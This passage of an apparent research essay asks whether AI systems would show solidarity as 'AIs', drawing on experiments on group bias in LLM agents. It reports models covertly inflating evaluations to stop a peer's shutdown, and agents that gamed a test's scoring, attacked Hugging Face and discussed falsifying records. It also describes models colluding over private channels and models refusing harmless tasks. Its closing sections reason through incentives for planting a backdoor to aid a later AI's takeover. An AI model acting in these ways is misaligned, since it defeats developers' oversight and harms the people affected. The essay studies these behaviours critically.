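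Agents did stay with their group when leaving offered only wealth. Chen offered agents free moves between rich, middling and poor groups. No agent accepted on eight of the 15 models, and at most 10% did on six more. Agents usually said they stayed because their own group had returned their support. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, but hardly any did on stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and o3. These agents valued partners who had treated them well, which is a more ordinary reason to stay than attachment to an arbitrary name.

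A betrayed agent's attachment to its group recovered best when the other members publicly reprimanded the offenders. On 14 of the 15 models, this worked better than an apology or the return of the stolen points. Chen sees this as further evidence for conformity, since a reprimand shows the agent what the group approves of. But a reprimand could also reassure the agent that the others are willing to protect it.

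### Wording, refusals and famous experiments

Chen repeated the main experiment with four wordings. The label effect in the costless task changed by three to five points, and calling the groups "teams" raised it to the maximum of 10 on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The history effect was also sensitive to wording on smaller models. On GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 3.77 to about zero when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose. On nine stronger models, it stayed above two points with every wording, so the evidence for it comes mainly from those models.

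Some models refuse to take part. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, divide points between groups, as in Tajfel's experiments. The model refused to divide points between Klee and Kandinsky groups 14% of the time when the prompt gave no hint that this was a psychology experiment, and 24% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. With nonsense groups assigned by a coin flip, naming the experiment instead reduced refusals from 19% to 10%. Adding one sentence about the model's personality cut refusals to below 5% in every version.

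Refusals distort any measure of favouritism because they remove some decisions and not others. Suppose a model refuses a quarter of the time, and its remaining answers show an average of 2.4 points of favouritism out of ten. If it would have split the points evenly in the cases it refused, its true average is 1.8. If it refused because it would otherwise have favoured its own group heavily, its true average is above 2.4. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main result and gives less weight to the modest favouritism in the remaining answers.

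A model's knowledge of a famous experiment may also lead it to behave as participants are expected to. Bose tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s, in which a participant answers a question about the length of a line after several people working for the experimenter have given the same obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never adopted the wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time when told it was taking part in a replication of Asch's work. Some of its answers gave the correct length, followed by a statement that it would follow the group.

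That rate fell to 39% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of unfamiliar symbols, as one would expect if the effect came partly from knowing the original experiment. But two Llama models hardly conformed in either version, even when Bose named the experiment, so the result may be particular to one model. Bose also tested the effect of naming an experiment in the prompt, not whether models recognise one without being told. The name "Asch conformity experiment" may simply have worked as an instruction to conform.

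This problem affects some of the evidence on arbitrary labels more than the rest. Chen's models all favoured the other group after watching their own group do so, and a model that was only reciting Tajfel's findings would have no reason to do that. The problem is more serious for the label effect in the costless task, because favouring one's own group there is just what a psychology textbook describes. The newest models' even splits are open to a similar doubt. GPT-6 Astra may have no preference between Blue and Gold, or it may recognise a test of bias and give the answer that looks fair.

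## Whether "AI" is a category that models act on

A model that favours Group Blue over Group Green may do so regardless of whether the group's members are AIs. Premise 4 requires that AI systems act on the category "AI" itself. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same choice about an AI and about a person, or about its own model family and another one.

### Dividing points between AIs and people

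*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, adapting the Bristol experiments for 64 agents in two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix, with the fair choices in the middle. The three kinds of matrix differed in how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained.

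When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group with all three matrices. Wang and colleagues then told agents that everyone in the other group was human. The favouritism disappeared, and the agents chose columns near the middle, much as they did when both recipients came from the same group.

This is close to the opposite of what premise 4 predicts. In the second version, every insider was an AI and every outsider was a person, so an agent that cared about AIs as such would have had an extra reason to favour its own group. It should have discriminated at least as much as when both groups were AIs.

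Wang and colleagues trace the agents' favouritism toward their own group to human writing. They think the agents had also learned a norm of treating people well, which held this favouritism back. The restraint depended on the agents believing that the others were human, and favouritism could return when they doubted it.

That is a danger to people who deal with such agents, but it is weak evidence of loyalty to AIs. An agent that doubts whether the outsiders are human presumably suspects they are AIs. If it then gives them less, it is discriminating against possible AIs, as it did when both groups consisted of agents.

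The agents gave up nothing in this task, and an even split doesn't show that they preferred people to AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites an older experiment by Xie and colleagues (2024), in which most agents sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in trust games. In a trust game, the first player sends money to a second, who can return some of it. The agents may have sent people more because they expected them to return more, not because they cared about them more.

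### Whose wrong answer a model adopts

Models seem to give extra weight to what other AIs say. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether models adopted wrong answers from Group Blue or Group Green, and also ran the same experiment with real categories.

Each of the 12 models first answered multiple-choice questions alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each question again in a fresh conversation, along with seven wrong answers from other participants. In one version, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and that the other participants were a mix of AI assistants and humans, and they labeled each answer with the kind of participant who gave it. In another version, the labels gave the participants' model families. The out-group was always GPT, because none of the 12 models belonged to that family.

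The researchers modelled their design on a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, who tested how often people adopted an obviously wrong answer. The last column below is the in-group rate minus the out-group rate.

| Who answered, and the line between the groups | No group labels | In-group gave the wrong answer | Out-group gave the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 1990 experiment | 32% | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
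| Models, Group Blue and Group Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| Models, own family and GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Models, AIs and humans | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

The AI label produced the largest increase of the three, from 13.3% to 17.4%. But the models did not discount human majorities to a statistically significant degree (13.3% to 11.8%). As a result, the distinction between AIs and humans had less effect overall than the meaningless one between Blue and Green. The models also adopted fewer wrong answers from GPT models than from humans, although GPT models are AIs too.

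*LLMs Trust Their Own* offers two explanations for the missing penalty. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which may protect human majorities from the usual distrust of outsiders. Alternatively, a model may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, so labelling them human adds no information and the rate should barely change.

The evidence on model families is less clear. Ten of the 12 models followed their own family more often than an unlabelled majority, but the average increase was not statistically significant. One small Llama model caused much of the uncertainty. It adopted 40.8% of the wrong answers without labels and fewer with any label. The increase is significant without that model, but the researchers could already see the results when they chose to exclude it.

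A model may also follow another AI's answer for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Most of the questions concerned science or logic, and a model could reasonably think that an AI assistant is more likely to get these right than an unknown person. In a separate test, describing the seven participants as "safety-aligned" raised the rate to 19.6%, more than describing them as AIs did. The models may therefore have read "AI assistant" as another sign of reliability. But competence can't explain the results for Blue and Green, so some of the increase for AIs may come from the same habit of trusting one's own group.

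Whether or not it reflects loyalty, this habit could affect people who work alongside several AIs. When one human gave the correct answer and the AI participants gave the wrong one, the models sided with the AIs more often than they did without the human. The human's dissent backfired less than when the lone dissenter belonged to another model family or colour group. A similar situation could arise if a human reviewer objected to a software change that several AI reviewers had approved, and an agent had to decide whose comments to act on.

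As with Blue and Green, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed most of these effects. With that change, neither the AI label nor the family labels made a significant difference. The models in this study are also much weaker than the best current ones, so the results are a poor guide to what a strong model would do after thinking about whom to trust.

### Liking how AIs write

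Models may unknowingly favour AIs. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They tended to choose the one that a language model had described.

This could put people at a disadvantage. If companies use AI assistants to choose suppliers, a small business owner who writes her own offers might lose orders to competitors who use a chatbot. But she could avoid this by using one too, because the assistant is responding to the text and not to her. Similarly, someone who likes Italian food may eat it every week without feeling any loyalty to Italians or caring whether the cook is Italian.

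Unlike a model that prefers AI-style writing, a model loyal to AIs would favour an AI whose writing sounded human and would not favour a person who wrote like an AI. Telling these motives apart therefore requires changing only the author label or only the text.

The preference might come from familiarity. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as one explanation for why models that grade answers tend to prefer their own. A language model finds text like its own easier to predict and may rate it highly for that reason, as people often like a tune more after hearing it a few times. Text by AIs may also be clearer on average, in which case choosing it would not be a bias.

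### Protecting another AI from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026) suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" after studying models that did much more than prefer a style. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* uses the term *peer-preservation* for a model disobeying its users to protect another model.

The experiments took place in a fictional AI company. One model had to evaluate another or manage the files it was stored in, and the company would shut the other model down if the first did its job faithfully. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown. It learned only about the other model and how well the two had worked together.

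All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested sometimes protected another model, for example by giving it a better evaluation than it deserved. When the other model had been cooperative, some models protected it in up to 99% of trials on some tasks. They also protected uncooperative models, but less often. Most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

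Acting against instructions seems closer to solidarity than sharing out points does, and the protection of uncooperative models suggests that models don't protect each other only to return past favours. But loyalty to a category doesn't easily explain the effect of past cooperation, because unhelpful AIs belong to the category too. The models' explanations also tended to mention relationships. According to Kahn, Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to the trust it had built with the other model, and Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would leave the other model without a partner.

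Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the team did "not really know" why models behaved this way. Possible explanations in the paper include playing a role, repeating patterns from training data, applying a learned aversion to harm too broadly, and having a genuine motive to preserve other models.

Later in 2026, other researchers repeated some of the experiments, then replaced the AI with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. They kept the history of working together the same. Across the four models tested this way, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. Another model that read their reports could almost always tell whether they were evaluating a person or an AI, so the models had registered the change.

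If the models were loyal only to other AIs, that loyalty would have disappeared when the colleague was human. The result fits much better with a general reluctance to harm colleagues, which models could have learned from human writing or from safety training.

The comparison doesn't rule out a small preference for AIs. The replication was designed to use about 50 trials for each combination of model, task and history. With two samples of that size and rates near 50%, chance alone often produces a difference of 10 percentage points. Being fired is also a different kind of loss from being shut down. If a model protected both equally but thought shutdown was much worse, it might have cared more about the human, and if it thought shutdown hardly mattered, it might have cared more about the AI. Comparing a person who might lose a job with an AI that might lose an equivalent assignment would avoid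 this problem.

### Own family against other families

Premise 4 would also fail if models were loyal to their own model family instead of to AIs in general. Cassel and colleagues checked for this while studying whether models act as if they care about each other's welfare. They tested five models in seven realistic settings. In some, a model could comfort another that was struggling, and in others it could give up resources the other needed.

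On average, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. The gaps averaged at most 13 percentage points across the settings, but were sometimes much larger in individual settings. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, although Cassel and colleagues failed to replicate one of these results. Gemini's bias came mainly from two settings.

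Cassel and colleagues then separated the other model's name from its actual identity. In one setting, Claude could share resources with a fellow worker. Claude shared in 51% of trials when the worker was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Changing the actual model had no significant effect, so Claude was responding to the name rather than to a familiar way of writing.

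Claude rarely mentioned the name when it explained these choices. When the worker had a Claude label, Claude usually said sharing was efficient. With other labels, Claude usually said it had to focus on its own task. Claude also rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable, so it was apparently not just helping the worker it thought would use the resources better. But a model might trust its own family more because a similar model's behavior is easier to predict. Cassel and colleagues don't know whether the bias comes from such trust or from Claude identifying with the name.

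The study shows that being an AI was not enough to get equal treatment. The workers in the 51% and 15% conditions were all AIs, and the label that changed Claude's behaviour was the name of one developer's product. The study can't show whether these models would favour another AI over a person, because all the recipients were AIs.

Names can also divide a whole team. Del Giudice and colleagues put agents from as many as five open model families in teams of nine to 25. In one game, the team had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, it had to vote members out until few enough remained. Every agent had the same goal, and none gained if a member of its own family won or survived. In each round, an agent voted and messaged two others of its choice.

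Del Giudice and colleagues measured how often a recipient then voted the same way as the sender. If recipients from the sender's own family follow its vote in six rounds out of ten, and recipients from other families do so in three out of ten, agreement within the family is twice as high as agreement across families. They also looked for clusters of agents that tended to agree, and scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

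| What the agents could see | Match with the labels in the leader election | Match with the labels in the exclusion game |
|---|---|---|
| No family names (scored against true families) | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

When the names were false, the agents divided mainly by those names rather than by the models they ran on. Colours such as teal and coral also divided them, and in one version of the exclusion game the match between clusters and colours reached 0.95. The agents found text from their own family slightly easier to predict whatever the labels were, so this couldn't explain why the clusters followed the labels. The division also harmed the teams, with true names lowering their success rate from 96% to 81% on average and leading the agents to write about 55% more text to reach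 a decision.

These agents may not have felt any attachment to their labels. A team that has to agree on whom to remove needs some way to choose, and "everyone called teal" is easy to propose and understand. That might explain why colours worked so well in the exclusion game. It is a less convincing explanation for the leader election, where a team needs only one name, or for a further experiment in which the elected leader's answer to a science question counted as the team's. Labels divided the agents there too and made correct answers less common.

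Whatever the cause, sharing the category "AI" did not keep these teams together. Self-categorization theory offers a possible reason. When everyone present is an AI, there is nobody to contrast AIs with, so the differences between model families stand out. Adding people to the team might change this, just as the managers in the hospital meeting gave doctors and nurses a reason to see themselves as "staff". A good test would put several people and several model families in one team and see whether the agents divided by model family or into AIs and people. None of these experiments did this. Wang and colleagues' comparison came closest, and there the presence of people removed the agents' favouritism instead of redirecting it towards AIs.

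### What the Hugging Face agents had in common

Laboratory experiments involve low stakes and short acquaintances, but in July 2026, agents worked together for days without permission while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

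The most detailed independent account of their reasons is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

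Many of the agents had received impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, so they shared the aim of making the automatic scoring system pass them anyway. A trick that worked for one agent could work for nearly all of them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

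Some agents went further and ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk for the benefit of what they called the "collective". The agents who organised the work often looked for volunteers who had little left to lose, which weakens the resemblance to a striking worker's sacrifice. Some candidates had already seen their answer in a way they believed would disqualify them, and one recruiter pointed out to such an agent that it would lose no points by helping and could save hundreds of others.

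Under the condition for costly loyalty, αG + r > c, an agent needed to care only a little about the others. Suppose it thinks it has only a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would destroy this chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain three. Even if it expects nothing in return, it should volunteer if α is above about 0.007, meaning it cares about another agent's success more than about 1/150 as much as its own. These numbers are invented, and some agents may have had better chances of passing, but the sacrifice was probably small for many of them.

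Expected return can't explain everything either, because some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when nobody could help them in return. This also took very little effort, but it suggests they were trying to help the group succeed.

There is less sign that the agents wanted AIs to win against people. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed falsifying their own records always wanted to fool the scoring system, not a human. They wrongly believed that a model would read those records to check how they had found their answers, so they were trying to deceive what they thought was another AI.

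The agents' written reasoning may not reveal their real motives. The investigators also relied heavily on other AI agents to read the large amount of material, and these often made mistakes. Cassel and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say whether concern for each other motivated the agents under study. They mention other possible explanations, such as habits the agents learned when their developer trained them in groups. The agents might also have thought of the whole collective as themselves, in which case helping it would be a form of self-interest.

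### Whether near-copies are a thin category

The cultural psychologist Michael Morris sees the agents as tribes. The comparison fits much of what happened on the board. The agents named themselves, divided up the work, developed rules about who could stop or veto an action, and pressured each other to contribute. *LLMs Trust Their Own* notes that they also called their group "the swarm" as well as "the collective".

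But if the agents on the board were a tribe, they shared much more than a label. They had the same developer and ran on only a few different models. They faced the same test and the same obstacle, and some had exactly the same task. Within hours they also had a history of questions, answers and favours, so by the time the attack began, a new arrival was joining a group more like Marx's factory workers than like people born on a Tuesday.

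This makes the number of agents that joined the attack less surprising. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Some may have cared about the group, but others may have copied the rest, as Chen's agents did after watching how their group behaved. The figure also covers only agents that had already been on the board for hours. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for the test never used the board, perhaps usually because they never found it.

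Near-copies have another reason to cooperate, which systems that share only the label "AI" lack. Two copies of one model that read the same request are likely to reason about it similarly. If one decides to help, that is evidence that the other will too, even if they never exchange a message. An agent that understands this might help because it wants to be the kind of agent whose copies all help. Cassel and colleagues report that one commentator has explained the incident in roughly this way. Such an agent would be acting on the similarity between its own reasoning and its copies' reasoning, and the category "AI" is far too broad to guarantee that similarity. A paperclip-maker and a staple-maker from different developers might reason differently about the same request.

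Even copies do not always side with each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with swarms of Claude agents. According to Cassel and colleagues, the agents colluded almost immediately when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted. The Hugging Face agents had mostly compatible goals, so they were never tested in this way. The Claude agents shared a developer, a model family and a name, which is much more than being "AI" alone would give them, but this did not prevent the sabotage.

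## Where AI systems differ from people

Researchers have tested the effects of group labels mostly on ordinary commercial and open models. A misaligned model with long-term goals of its own might behave differently. Whether research on people helps predict such a model's behaviour depends on which causes of favouritism the model would share with them.

### Which human causes a model could have

Coalition tracking seems the least likely of the explanations for human favouritism to carry over to AI systems. It relies on an evolved ability that language models don't have, although training might produce a substitute. If a developer trains agents in teams and rewards each agent for its team's score, agents that can tell who will help them will score higher, and training will strengthen that ability. But such an agent would look for useful partners, which could include people.

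Hogg's uncertainty reduction theory depends on people's discomfort at not knowing how to act. Nobody knows whether a model can feel anything like that discomfort, but group labels might still influence a model most in an unfamiliar situation. When a prompt contains little except two group names, the model has little else to base its answer on. An agent repairing a company's software has instructions, files and test results to go on, so a label alone should influence it less than it would influence an agent in an experiment with such a prompt.

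Social identity theory applies to agents whose self-image includes the group and who want the group to compare well with others. Developers supply something like the self-image when they train chatbots to describe themselves as an AI made by a particular company. They have no obvious reason to make a model want AIs to outshine people, and a company that sells assistants has good reason not to. Self-categorization theory requires less, since an agent only has to shift between "I" and "we" as the situation changes. Language models can at least write as if they were making this shift.

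Models can also act on expected reciprocity when they have a record of who helped whom, as Chen's agents did. In the backdoor case, though, the earlier model will probably be out of use before the later one could return the favour. People often favour insiders even when the favour can't be returned, which Yamagishi attributed to a habit that benefits them in ordinary life. A model has no ordinary life in which to form this habit, so it would have to learn it from human writing or from training alongside other agents.

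Norms remain the easiest cause for a model to share, since it can learn them from text.

### Loyalty learned from text

Learning from text is therefore the strongest argument for transfer. Hu and colleagues showed that the choice of training text strongly affects how much models praise "us", and that text also includes a great deal about AI. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", robots all over the world unite and kill every human but one. Novels and films have repeated the plot for a century. Developers then train models to say that they are AIs. The category "AI" comes with a story about what its members do, unlike a category such as "born on a Tuesday". This partly answers Carlsmith's question of why anyone should single out loyalty to AIs.

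Those stories include the idea of divided robots as well as united ones. In *R.U.R.*, the factory's director plans to build the next robots in different countries, with different colours and languages, so that each factory's robots will hate those from other factories. The plan comes too late, but a model trained on the play still learns the idea from it.

The main objection is that imitating a pattern under a prompt is different from having a lasting goal. A model can write a villain's speech for one user and a soup recipe for the next. To plant a backdoor for a later AI, it would have to favour AIs even when its task doesn't mention groups, keep doing so across conversations, and put this ahead of its other goals. Chen's agents favoured the *other* group after reading a log in which members of their own group had favoured it. People conform too, but a union member of 20 years doesn't usually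 change sides after reading a page about disloyal members.

This objection is weaker when the prompt is repeated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days reading messages from the "collective", so even an imitated loyalty could have guided them as long as the messages continued. Training could also make the pattern more permanent if agents that helped each other scored higher. Imitation could well lead agents to collude during a shared task, but it is a much less convincing reason to expect a model working alone to take risks for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

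### Conditions that help and hinder

AI systems meet several of the conditions that help human categories to act together, some of them to an extreme degree.

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and these copies may be able to avoid the free-rider problem. Olson's self-interested member contributes only if V ÷ n, one member's share of the benefit from that contribution, is greater than the cost c. But near-copies will probably all make the same choice. If all n contribute, each receives n × (V ÷ n) = V, so the condition becomes V > c. If Olson's 10,000 grain growers were copies of each other, each would compare the $500 cost of lobbying with $10,000 instead of $1. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this. The argument also doesn't extend to AIs in general.

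Systems from different developers still have a lot in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of models' legal judgments with people's, points to similar architectures, the shared task of predicting the next word, and overlapping methods of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. These similarities should help AIs predict each other, but they don't necessarily create solidarity.

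People also treat AI systems alike in important ways. Developers can shut down or retrain any of them, and none can take its developer to court. Common treatment helped unite the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, but slavery threatened all of them at once. A developer usually retires a model because it has a better one, so retiring one AI often benefits another.

Fast communication is a clearer advantage. Unlike any crowd of strikers, agents can exchange thousands of words in seconds, and each can read all of a long shared record.

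Most of the obstacles to solidarity come from developers' control. A developer that finds a model favouring other AIs can retrain it, whereas an employer can't edit a union member's convictions. Retraining could backfire, though, if it removed only the loyalty the developer could see and left the model better at hiding the rest. Many models also keep little or nothing from one conversation to the next, so they can't remember who defected or build up the shared history that strengthened favouritism in Chen's experiments. Notes and message boards partly make up for this.

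An AI may also have trouble telling who belongs to its group. Anyone can type "I am an AI", and Claude helped a GPT model labelled as Claude far more often than a Claude model labelled as GPT. An AI loyal to its group would therefore be easy to exploit. A developer could pose as a fellow conspirator to see which models offered to help. Models that knew about this would have reason to distrust every appeal from a stranger.

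AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so developers can reward a model for cooperating and punish it for helping a rival. This dependence will shrink if AI systems and robots take over more of the work. For now, these conditions favour cooperation among copies of one model much more than solidarity among AIs in general.

### How much "human" binds people

"AI" covers systems with different developers, jobs and goals, so for a model, being an AI may be more like being human than like belonging to a class or a nation. People mostly deal with other people, so they seldom need to think about being human.

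*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) introduced a scale that measures how much people care about all of humanity and not only their own groups. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 such things as how close they feel to people all over the world, and answer the same questions about their community and country. *Identification With All Humanity, Support for Refugees and for Extreme Counter-Terrorism Measures* (Bassett and Cleveland, 2019) summarises the results. The average score for humanity is about 3, or "somewhat". Americans score about half a point higher for their community and country, and fewer than 15% of people identify as strongly with humanity as with those narrower groups.

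A few people have acted on their identification with all humanity at enormous risk. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* cites studies suggesting that the quality most shared by people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust was a sense of "belonging to one human family". But researchers chose these people because they had acted, so the studies can't show how many others felt the same and did nothing.

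*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) tested the category's influence with real money. The researchers recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries and gave each person ten tokens to keep or put into a local or a world account. They tripled every token in the world account and divided the result among 12 people from three countries. For each token contributed, the contributor got back a quarter of a token, so c was 0.75, and the other 11 people gained 2.75 between them. A person who expects nothing in return should therefore contribute if α is above 0.75 ÷ 2.75, or about 0.27.

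People in all six countries felt less attached to the world than to their country or local community. Even so, those with the highest possible score for identifying with the world put 1.77 more of their ten tokens into the world account than those with the lowest. About 40% of the link between identification and giving seemed to come from expecting others to contribute more, so some of it was closer to an alliance than to solidarity. People who identified with the world also gave more to local and national accounts in other rounds, so the questionnaire may partly measure generosity to everyone.

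A nearby group can draw support away from a broader one. In *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani, 2025), people played in groups of six, each split into two groups of three. Each round, a player could keep a coin or invest it in the larger group, which paid all six members two coins if at least four invested. Players invested in the larger group 68.1% of the time. This fell to 44.7% when they could instead invest in their own group of three, which needed only two investors to pay its members the same amount. Raising the larger group's payment to 2.5 coins brought the figure back up to 60.7%. An AI model's smaller group might be its model family, and the model might abandon that family for a coalition of all AI systems only if the coalition offered more.

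A common threat doesn't reliably strengthen identification with the broader category either. In *Potential Changes in Ties With People All Over the World*, Hamer, Boczkowska and colleagues (2024) followed 762 Polish adults through the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their average identification with humanity was 2.91 out of 5 in March 2020, early summer and December. *Global human identification*, an editorial that introduces several studies, reports that identification fell over two months of strict lockdown in Spain and Chile. It also describes an experiment that made Americans feel a stronger bond with humanity but did not increase their concern for humanity or their willingness to help slow the disease.

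Some evidence about identification with humanity is more encouraging. In *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,537 people from many countries. Identification with humanity best predicted whether respondents said they would donate masks or help a sick stranger. They identified about as strongly with humanity (4.04) as with their nation (3.99). But the questions were hypothetical, and 72% of respondents had a university degree.

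If models identify with AI systems as a group the way people identify with humanity, most models would feel a mild attachment that a closer group could easily outweigh. Two differences limit the comparison. A disposition as rare as the rescuers' would stay rare among people, but if one widely used model had it, thousands of copies would share it. Also, people who care about all of humanity tend to be less hostile to outsiders, so an AI with the same attitude might extend it to people instead of turning against them.

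### When "AI" fits better than a model family

Self-categorization theory suggests another way to compare the two levels. It predicts that a category will come to mind more readily when its meta-contrast ratio is high. Research on the similarity of models' answers provides some of the figures needed to estimate that ratio.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how far apart in meaning 18 models' answers to 279 open-ended prompts were. The average distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model and 0.176, about 1.7 times as far, between answers from different models. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts, were 0.895 apart. The ratio might be a little different if families were compared instead of models, because several of the 18 models came from the same family. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models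 from the same family tend to use language in similar ways.

Models from different families also resemble each other more than people do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people and found that answers from different model families were generally more alike than answers from different people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an AI judge rated a model's story as similar to a human's at most 3.9% of the time, and as similar to another model's much more often.

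Suppose, for example, that a team has two copies of model A and two of model B. I assume that two people's answers differ by 0.35 and that a person's answer differs from an AI's by 0.40. I made up these two figures, but the figures for models are measured.

| Who is in the team | Ratio for AI against human | Ratio for A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Four AIs | None, since nobody is human | 1.7 |
| Four AIs and two people | 2.2 | 1.7 |
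| Four AIs and four people | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The six pairs of AIs differ by 0.151 on average. With two people in the team, including their one pair raises the average difference within the categories to 0.179. The average difference between the categories is 0.40, so the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.179, or 2.2. Four people form six pairs, which raises the average within the categories to about 0.25 and lowers the ratio to 1.6. Adding people therefore makes "AI" stand out at first, but adding more makes the category fit less well because people differ so much from each other.

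Whether AIs would see themselves as one group depends on what they compare. Misaligned AIs would have reason to compare goals, and an AI that wants to make paperclips may have goals as different from those of an AI that wants to make staples as from any human's. If they compared who could be shut down, all the AIs would be alike and all the people would differ from them, so the category "AI" would fit perfectly.

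People seem to feel slightly closer to each other when they think about machines. In one of the six studies in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020), some participants read that robots were taking more jobs, and others read that this trend was a myth. The first group then reported about 0.2 standard deviations less prejudice towards other groups of people. By the same reasoning, the presence of people could make AIs feel closer to each other, although Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests the opposite.

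### Whether to help a rival AI

Even a model that sees itself primarily as an AI has to decide whether loyalty is worth the sacrifice. We can apply the condition for making that sacrifice, αG + r > c, to the backdoor case by counting resources. If one point is 1% of everything that a successful takeover would put under the staple-maker's control, the staple-maker would gain 100 points from taking over. If the backdoor raises its chance of success by one percentage point, G is 1.

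How much the earlier model would lose depends on its prospects. The table compares a closely watched model that expects a fairly good deal from people with a barely watched one that expects almost nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| | Closely watched, good prospects | Barely watched, poor prospects |
|---|---|---|
| What the model expects from people | 5 points | 1 point |
| Chance that the developer catches it | 20% | 0.5% |
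| Expected loss from discovery | 1 | 0.005 |
| Expected loss from a staple-maker's takeover | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total cost, c | 1.05 | 0.015 |
| α needed if nothing comes back | Above 1.05 | Above 0.015 |

The first model would have to care about the staple-maker's gains more than its own. The second would need to care only roughly one sixty-seventh as much. Weak loyalty would therefore be enough if developers monitored their models poorly and offered them little, but even strong loyalty would not be enough if developers monitored them well and offered them a lot.

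So far this leaves out the people who would lose control. If the model also cares about them, and they would lose roughly what the staple-maker gained, then its decision depends on the gap between its α for AIs and its α for people. A model with an α of 0.10 for AIs and 0.09 for people would refuse in the second case, because the gap is only 0.01. With the weights of 0.90 and 0.48 that Chen and Li found among students, the gap would be 0.42, and the model would plant the backdoor in the second case but refuse in the first.

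Those weights may not apply when the stakes are so high. A model might also give extra weight to being honest or following instructions, which would be a further reason not to act in solidarity with other AI systems.

### Alliance without loyalty

The term r can be large enough to satisfy the condition without α. Suppose the staple-maker promises to share five points after a takeover, and the barely watched model thinks there is an even chance that it will keep the promise. The expected return from the backdoor is then 0.01 × 5 × 0.5, or 0.025 points. This exceeds the 0.015 points the model gives up by helping, so it should help even if α is zero.

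Ruthenis argues that several AIs of about equal ability would often combine in this way, even if their goals conflicted with each other's as well as with people's. Some people hope to stay in control by playing such AIs off against one another, since the AIs would have no mutual loyalty. Ruthenis agrees that they would have none but thinks the plan would still fail.

Powerful parties can usually bargain with each other more easily than with the weak. They understand each other's hints, meet more often and can revise an agreement many times before a weaker party has made its first proposal. Those present at each meeting can protect their interests, so the final agreement tends to suit those who attended the most meetings. Ruthenis thinks very capable AIs might also be able to inspect each other's code or predict each other's decisions, but regards these abilities as extreme cases of the same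 advantage and as unnecessary to the argument.

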